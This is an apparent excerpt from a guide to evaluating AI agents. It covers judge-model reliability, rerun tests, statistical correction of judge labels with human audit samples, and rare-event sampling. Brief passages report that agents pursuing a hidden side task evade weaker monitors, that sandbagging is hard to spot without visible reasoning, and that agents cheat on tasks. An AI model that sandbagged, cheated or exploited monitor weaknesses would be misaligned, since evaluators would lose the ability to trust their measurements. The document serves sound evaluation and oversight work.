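A model asked a precise question finds only the behaviour the question describes. Evaluators can partly solve this by starting with a broad question, such as "identify any errors", and by adding an "other" category that requires an explanation. They should also read some randomly chosen transcripts themselves. If an unexpected problem affects 5% of runs, reading 60 random transcripts gives about a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, and takes 15 hours at 15 minutes each.

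The judge model may also share the agent's mistakes. If an agent wrongly assumes that only the login form checks passwords, a judge model built on the same language model may accept the assumption. *Seven simple steps* warns that judge models sometimes favour their own outputs or those of similar models. Using a judge model from another company is a sensible precaution, and so is comparing two judge models. Kapoor and colleagues compared GPT-5 with Claude Sonnet 4 on one label and found a kappa of 0.82 for their agreement.

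Agreement between models is weak evidence when they all lack the same information. In *Action-Space Shaping for LLM Agents* (2026), a program sorted failures into seven types, and three language models then labelled 150 of those failures. The program had assigned 45 of the 150 to two types that none of the models ever chose. Those types depended on technical records that the researchers had left out of the text the models read, so more judge models would not have helped, though including the records might have.

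A judge model doesn't always need the ability that the agent lacked. Some of Canale and Soulis's tasks hide information in photographs and QR codes. Two of the 13 judge models could read only text, but they repaired these failures about as well as the others, because in many cases the agent had never opened the image. A text-only model can detect that from the list of actions.

Stronger agents may be harder to monitor. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes an experiment in which agents pursued a second task alongside their assigned one while another model tried to detect the second task. Detection depended on how strong the monitoring model was relative to the agent. Evaluators who have checked a judge model on last year's agents therefore need to check it again on new ones.

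*Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) notes that judge models can also be unreliable on long transcripts. Splitting a transcript makes it easier to find a single event, such as a tool crash, but can hide the connection between events. In the password example, the search that timed out at step 8 and the failed test at step 17 might end up in different pieces. The evaluator can have the judge model summarise each piece and then read all the summaries together, but this works only if the summary of the earlier piece mentions the timeout. Nobody yet knows how quickly accuracy falls with length, so the sample a person checks should include some of the longest transcripts.

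Judge models can also write convincing explanations that nobody has tested. In et al. had GPT-5.1 score models' explanations of failures, partly on how well they matched experts' explanations. The models ranked in much the same order when two other judge models did the scoring. The ranking shows which models explain failures much as the experts did, but the experts hadn't tested their explanations either.

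### Testing an explanation by running the agent again

Evaluators can test a judge model's correction by rerunning the agent with it and comparing the results with restarts that repeat the original action. The restored environment has to match the original. Canale and Soulis's program checks this by repeating every earlier action and comparing each output with the original, byte for byte. The environments may still differ even when the outputs are identical, and *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation* (2026) studies how randomness and hidden state affect such reruns.

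Testing every failure in this way can cost more than the evaluation itself. Suppose 160 of the 400 runs in the worked example fail. Five continuations with the correction and five without, each covering half a run on average, use as many tokens per failure as five full runs. Testing all 160 would therefore use as many tokens as 800 runs, twice the original number. Before grading, that would cost $1,600 for the ten-minute tasks and $320,000 for the 32-hour tasks. Testing a random sample of 20 failures would cost $200 and $40,000, respectively. Kapoor and colleagues said such tests were beyond their budget.

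When the suspected cause lies in the environment and affects many tasks, a cheaper test is to fix the environment and rerun the benchmark. *Introducing Docent* gives an example from InterCode, a coding benchmark on which agents kept trying to use software packages that weren't installed. Adding the packages raised GPT-4o's success rate from 68.6% to 78%. The test takes only one more pass through the benchmark, but with a single pass before and after the fix, some of the gain may be due to chance.

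The evaluator can also rerun a single decision. To test whether an agent went wrong because of the information it had at that moment, *Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026) changes only that information and compares the agent's next decisions. For the password task, the evaluator could add the missing search results and see whether the agent opens the server code. Each repeat takes one model call, but it doesn't show whether the agent would have gone on to repair the server.

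Even a full rerun shows only that a correction works, and Canale and Soulis point out that an effective correction may come later than the original mistake. Finding a correction that works may be enough for a developer who wants to prevent failures, but an evaluator who wants to report what share of failures began with a wrong plan still needs a definition of what counts as the cause and people to apply it.

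### Reasoning that isn't in the transcript

AISI reported in December 2026 that leading models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. The transcript of such a run contains the agent's commands, their outputs and the final answer, but not the agent's reasons for choosing those actions. In the password example, a reader would see a failed test and then the end of the run. The agent might have decided that the test was out of date, or it might have overlooked the result, and the reader would need to label these two cases differently.

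In METR's tests on MALT, access to the agent's reasoning made little difference to detecting cheating, because cheating usually shows up in the code. It mattered much more for detecting sandbagging, since a deliberate mistake can look the same as an honest one. The results hardly changed when METR rewrote the reasoning to make it shorter, vaguer or a mixture of languages, so judge models can apparently still use reasoning that is hard to read.

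This also limits how far the conclusion about GPT-5 applies to newer models. METR found in 2025 that when a model needed written reasoning to use a clue, the reasoning almost always showed that it had used the clue. That is reassuring only for problems that a model can't solve without written reasoning, and there are fewer of those now.

If a transcript leaves out the agent's reasons, having more judge models read it won't recover them. Reruns are less affected by this omission because they depend on the agent's actions and results. They can show that the agent would have succeeded if it had investigated the failed test, but not why it didn't investigate.

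## Correcting a cheap measurement with a small careful one

Judge models and estimated human times cost little, but their errors are often in the same direction. An evaluator can remove this bias and still save some money by measuring everything cheaply and also carefully measuring a random subset, called the audit sample. The evaluator then takes the average amount by which the careful measurements exceed the cheap ones in the audit sample, which may be negative, and adds it to the cheap average for everything.

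corrected average = cheap average over all N items + average of (careful − cheap) over the n audited items

Because the audit sample is random, the average difference in it is an unbiased estimate of the average difference in the whole set. The evaluator doesn't need to know why the cheap measurement is wrong. The variance of the corrected average is about

variance of the differences / n + variance of the cheap measurements / N

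Survey statisticians call this double sampling or two-phase sampling. *Auxiliary Information and A Priori Values in Construction of Improved Estimators* (2007) describes a large first sample that records only a related quantity, and a smaller second sample that records both that and the quantity of interest. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) brought the idea to machine learning as prediction-powered inference (PPI), in a paper of the same name. *PPI is the Difference Estimator* (Mozer, 2026) shows that for averages the PPI formula is identical to one Cassel and colleagues published in 1976.

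### How many readings a judge model saves

Suppose a judge model flags 12% of 2,000 transcripts as cases where the agent ignored a failed test. People read a random 200 and find that the judge missed the behaviour in ten (5%) and wrongly flagged four (2%). In this sample the judge's rate is 3 percentage points too low, so the corrected rate for the full set is 15%.

Each difference is 1 for a miss, −1 for a false flag and 0 otherwise, so the variance of the differences is 0.05 + 0.02 − 0.03², or 0.069. The variance of the judge's labels is 0.12 × 0.88, or 0.106.

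standard error = √(0.069/200 + 0.106/2,000) ≈ 0.020

The corrected rate therefore has a standard error of 2.0 points. The formula treats the two samples as separate, but the 200 transcripts are part of the 2,000, so the exact figure is slightly lower, at 1.9. Without the correction, the evaluator would report 12% with a 95% confidence interval of 10.6% to 13.4%, which doesn't contain the corrected rate.

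Without the judge model, people would have to read about 320 transcripts to reach a standard error of 2.0 points, so using it saves 120 readings. At 15 minutes each and $150 an hour, those 120 readings would cost $4,500. Running the judge on all 2,000 transcripts would cost about $290 at the price per run estimated earlier for the Holistic Agent Leaderboard.

If the judge misses only 1.5% and wrongly flags 0.5%, the corrected rate is 13% with a standard error of 1.2 points. The same 200 human readings then give about as much precision as 740 would without the judge. The table shows how many transcripts people need to read if the judge has read a very large number.

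| | Standard error of 2 points | Standard error of 1 point |
|---|---|---|
| No judge, true rate 15% | 319 | 1,275 |
| Judge that misses 5% and wrongly flags 2% | 173 | 691 |
| Judge that misses 1.5% and wrongly flags 0.5% | 50 | 199 |

The 50 in the bottom row is too optimistic. Fifty readings would contain one error by the judge on average, and none 36% of the time. With no errors in the sample, the evaluator would calculate a variance of zero for the differences, as though the judge were perfect.

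Correcting a good judge may not make the result more accurate. Without correction, the better judge's rate is 1 point too low and has a random error of 0.7 points, so its typical total error is 1.2 points, the same as the standard error after correction. But the evaluator needs the audit to find out that the judge is this good.

A bad judge can make the estimate worse. If the judge flagged 12% of transcripts at random, the 200 human readings would be worth only about 105, because the correction would add the judge's noise to them. *PPI++* (2023) avoids this by giving the judge's labels a weight, λ:

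corrected average = careful average over the audit sample + λ × (cheap average over all items − cheap average over the audit sample)

Setting λ = 1 gives the original formula, and setting λ = 0 ignores the judge. The best λ is zero for the random judge and about 0.7 for the first judge, where it raises the value of the 200 readings from 320 to about 365.

Evaluators often use human labels to improve the judge's instructions. They then need a fresh audit sample, because the judge will look better on the transcripts used to improve it than on others. Riaño (2026), in *Model-assisted estimation with a training subsample*, describes the same problem in surveys. When statisticians fit a flexible model to a sample, the model's errors are smaller on that sample than elsewhere, so the confidence intervals are too narrow.

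### The limit on savings

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that for yes-or-no labels, no unbiased correction of this kind can multiply the value of the human labels by more than

1 / (1 − ρ²)

where ρ is the correlation between the judge's labels and the careful ones. For the first judge, ρ² is about 0.5, so even if it read unlimited transcripts, 200 human readings would be worth at most about 400. For the better judge, ρ² is 0.83 and the limit is nearly six times.

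They also show that ρ² is at most 0.5 if the judge grades correctly no more often than the agent succeeds, so such a judge can at best halve the number of human labels needed. On MMLU, yes-or-no judging cut the number of labels needed by more than half only when leading models graded the much weaker Llama 2 7B.

This limit matters less when judging is much easier than doing the task, so it is less of a problem when the judge only has to notice that the agent never opened a file than when the judge has to decide whether a long research report is correct.

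How often a judge agrees with people is a poor guide to how much human reading it saves. If people would flag 15% of transcripts, a judge that never flags any agrees with them 85% of the time, but they still have to read as many transcripts as they would without it.

GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of professional work, shows that a grader can seem good and still save little. Experts compare an AI's work with a professional's without being told which is which, and each comparison takes over an hour. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) used nine comparisons per task for each model. At that rate, the 220 public tasks require 1,980 comparisons per model, or roughly 2,000 hours.

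They also built an automated grader based on GPT-5. It agreed with the experts 65.7% of the time, while the experts agreed with one another 70.8% of the time, so it looks almost as good as a second expert. Agreement counts as a full point when two graders give the same verdict and half a point when only one of them calls a tie.

But if we ignore ties and assume each side wins half the comparisons, 65.7% agreement means a correlation of only 0.31. By the formula above, adding the grader's verdicts would then help no more than collecting 11% more expert verdicts. Using a second expert's verdicts instead of the grader's would help only as much as collecting 21% more, so much of the problem is that experts disagree about which work is better.

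The grader also agreed less with experts on work by capable OpenAI models, possibly because it favours outputs like its own. Patwardhan and colleagues excluded 12 of the 220 tasks because the grader couldn't grade them reliably, and they don't consider it a full substitute for experts.

People make mistakes when grading agents too. In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026), graduate students watched recordings of agents operating phones, and pairs of them agreed 88.4% of the time on whether a run had succeeded. A correction based on their labels would estimate the success rate the students would report if they watched every run, so it would include their mistakes.

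### Correcting estimated human times

The same method works for human completion times. The evaluator estimates the time for every task, picks a few tasks at random and pays people to complete them. The correction should use logarithms of the times because errors in time estimates, like differences between people's times, are usually multiplicative.

For example, suppose an evaluator estimates how long people would take on each of 50 tasks, and the geometric mean of the estimates is eight hours. Two people then complete each of ten tasks chosen at random from the 50, and on average they take 1.5 times as long as estimated. Multiplying all the estimates by 1.5 raises the mean to 12 hours and each agent's time horizon by the same factor.

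If the estimates are typically off by a factor of two, and the average of two people's times by a factor of 1.8, the corrected mean is typically off by a factor of about 1.3. If task lengths typically vary by a factor of ten, the mean of the ten measured tasks alone would be off by a factor of about two. For the 32-hour tasks in the worked example, two baselines on each of the ten tasks would cost $96,000, compared with $480,000 for two on each of the 50.

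One correction for all tasks is not enough if the errors depend on task length. For example, if estimates are correct for short tasks but half the true time for long ones, a factor of 1.4 is wrong for both. The evaluator needs a separate random sample for each range of estimated times, especially around the horizons of the agents under test. Separate samples would also correct the bias described earlier, in which tasks labelled 16 hours typically take 12.

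### Why convenient samples fail

Measuring only the tasks that people can finish quickly can give the wrong correction. Suppose the time estimates are right for 30 short tasks, but 20 long tasks take twice as long as estimated. A random sample of all 50 would point to an average correction of about 1.3 (the geometric mean). A sample of short tasks would suggest that no correction is needed, and measuring all 30 of them would make that result more precise without fixing the error.

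The times METR has already measured are not a random audit sample either, because people are more likely to finish some tasks than others. Even if the evaluator chooses ten tasks at random, but nobody finishes three of them and the evaluator drops those three, the remaining seven are probably easier for people than the full set. The evaluator has to pay for more attempts or limit the conclusion to tasks that people can finish.

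A convenience sample of agent transcripts could overstate a judge model's accuracy, because short transcripts are quicker for people to read and probably easier for the model to label. *Skill Coverage* (2026), which uses a judge model to label agent transcripts, avoided such a sample by fixing a sampling plan before people began labelling.

### Rare events

If people read 300 random transcripts and find no cheating, the true rate could still be about 1%. At that rate, the chance of seeing no cases is 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9%. In general, finding no cases in n readings gives a 95% upper limit of about 3/n on the rate. Showing that the rate is below one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 readings, costing $112,500 at $37.50 each.

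Much lower rates can still matter. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) points out that if a model is widely used, people may encounter a one-in-a-million behaviour thousands of times a day.

An evaluator can learn more from the same number of human-read transcripts by choosing suspicious ones more often, as long as every transcript has a known chance of being chosen. Each case found is then weighted by one divided by that chance. Suppose a judge model flags 500 of 10,000 transcripts as suspicious. People read 200 of the flagged transcripts, so each one they read stands for 2.5. They also read 300 of the other 9,500, so each of those stands for about 32.

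If people find 30 cases of cheating among the suspicious transcripts and none among the others, the estimate is 75 cases, or 0.75%. A plain random sample of 500 would contain only about four cases and give a much less precise estimate.

But the 300 unsuspicious transcripts are still consistent with a cheating rate of up to about 1% among the other 9,500, or about 95 missed cases. Finding one case of cheating among the 300 would raise the estimate from 75 to 107. Weighted sampling therefore gives a good estimate of the cheating the judge detects, but can't rule out cheating it misses.

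Researchers use a similar method to make rare outputs appear more often. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) draws responses from a second model, which should produce harmful responses more often, and weights each response by how much more or less likely it is under the original model than under the second. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling* uses more of the sampling budget on promising partial responses and needs no second model. Both estimate the risk for a given prompt. They may be harder to apply to agents, because an agent run may involve hundreds of model calls and a changing environment.

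*Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) directs extra runs to prompts where a first, shallow test may have missed a failure. This helps a developer find examples to fix but doesn't estimate the overall failure rate.

### Tests on real evaluations

In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested ways to correct an LLM judge's results, using people's votes between answers from Claude Opus 4 and three other models. They kept a random 10% of the votes, 41 to 49 per pair of models, and used GPT-4o-mini or GPT-5.2 to judge the rest. They repeated this 1,000 times and checked how often the 90% confidence intervals contained the result of the full vote.

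For three of the six combinations of judge and model pair, the uncorrected intervals never contained the true value. With PPI++, about 90% did, as intended, and the intervals were 27 to 30 percentage points wide. The ordinary formula applied to the human votes alone would give narrower intervals, about 23 to 26 points wide. The correction therefore removed the bias, but with judges this weak it did not reduce the number of human votes needed.

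A correction can also reverse a conclusion. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) gives a constructed example in which a student tests whether a "plain writing" mode improves a chatbot's answers. The judge model is biased toward long answers, and plain writing makes them shorter, so its judgments show no improvement. The student then labels 15 random answers from each version without knowing which version they came from. Correcting the result with these labels shows that the mode helps.

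*Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) extends the method to search results, where people label individual documents but the score applies to a whole list. It tests the extension on a public benchmark and in a live product experiment.

Evaluators who want separate rates for many failure categories may have only a few human labels for each. A single average correction would be biased, because a judge may miss refusals but overreport bad plans. For each category, Emmenegger, Stahler and Podimata (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Inference Across Many Tasks for AI Evaluation & Social Science Research*, use the other categories to learn how a judge's scores translate into human scores, then correct the result with that category's own human labels.

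They tested this on chatbots' answers to election questions, measuring how much the answers changed when the chatbot received different information about the user. The method made the confidence intervals substantially narrower when human labels were scarce. But they prove that, with large samples, it beats PPI++ only if the relationship between the judge's scores and the human scores is curved. If the judge gives yes-or-no labels, its scores have only two values, so a straight line always fits the relationship. To get this gain, an evaluator should have the judge give a graded score, such as its confidence from 1 to 10.

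### When a correction expires

A correction describes one judge model's errors on one agent's runs. It may become invalid if the evaluator changes the judge, its instructions, the tasks or the agent. Mozer warns that providers often update models without notice, so one version of the judge may label the audit sample and another the remaining transcripts. Saving the audited transcripts lets the evaluator run a new judge on them without paying people to read them again.

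A new agent is a bigger problem because it may fail in ways the judge doesn't recognise. Suppose the judge flags 12% of the new agent's runs, the same as for the old agent, but now misses failures in 9% of all runs and wrongly flags 1%. The true failure rate is 20%. Reusing the old correction of 3 points gives 15% for both agents and hides the difference. Collecting more labels on the old agent would not help, because Mozer shows that when two groups share one correction, the bias in their comparison is the difference between the judge's average errors on them, whatever the size of the audit sample.

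Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a severe case of this. The test used another correction, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which relies on the judge's sensitivity (the share of correct answers it accepts) and specificity (the share of wrong answers it rejects):

true rate = (judged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

These two error rates can depend on the model being graded as well as on the judge, so rates measured on one model may be wrong for the next. On biology questions, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but the judge, Mistral Large, scored it 12.7 points lower. Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates widened that gap to 33.0 points (95% interval 19.4 to 49.3).

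The correction made the result worse because the judge was much better at grading Qwen than Gemma. The formula's denominator, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses, was 0.38 for Qwen but only 0.09 for Gemma. Dividing by such small numbers magnifies any mismatch. A separate PPI++ correction for each model correctly put Gemma ahead, by 14.9 points, but the interval of 5.9 to 23.7 points still did not include the true difference.

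*Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) proposes keeping an old correction and checking it on a small, carefully measured sample from each new system, time period or group of tasks. If the average remaining error is clearly different from zero, the correction is no longer valid.

This check takes little reading only when the error is large. In the example with the new agent, the old correction is wrong by 5 points, and people would have to read about 290 of the new agent's transcripts to have an 80% chance of detecting that. Estimating a new correction with a standard error of roughly 2 points takes only about 200 transcripts, so an evaluator comparing agents might as well draw a new audit sample for each one.
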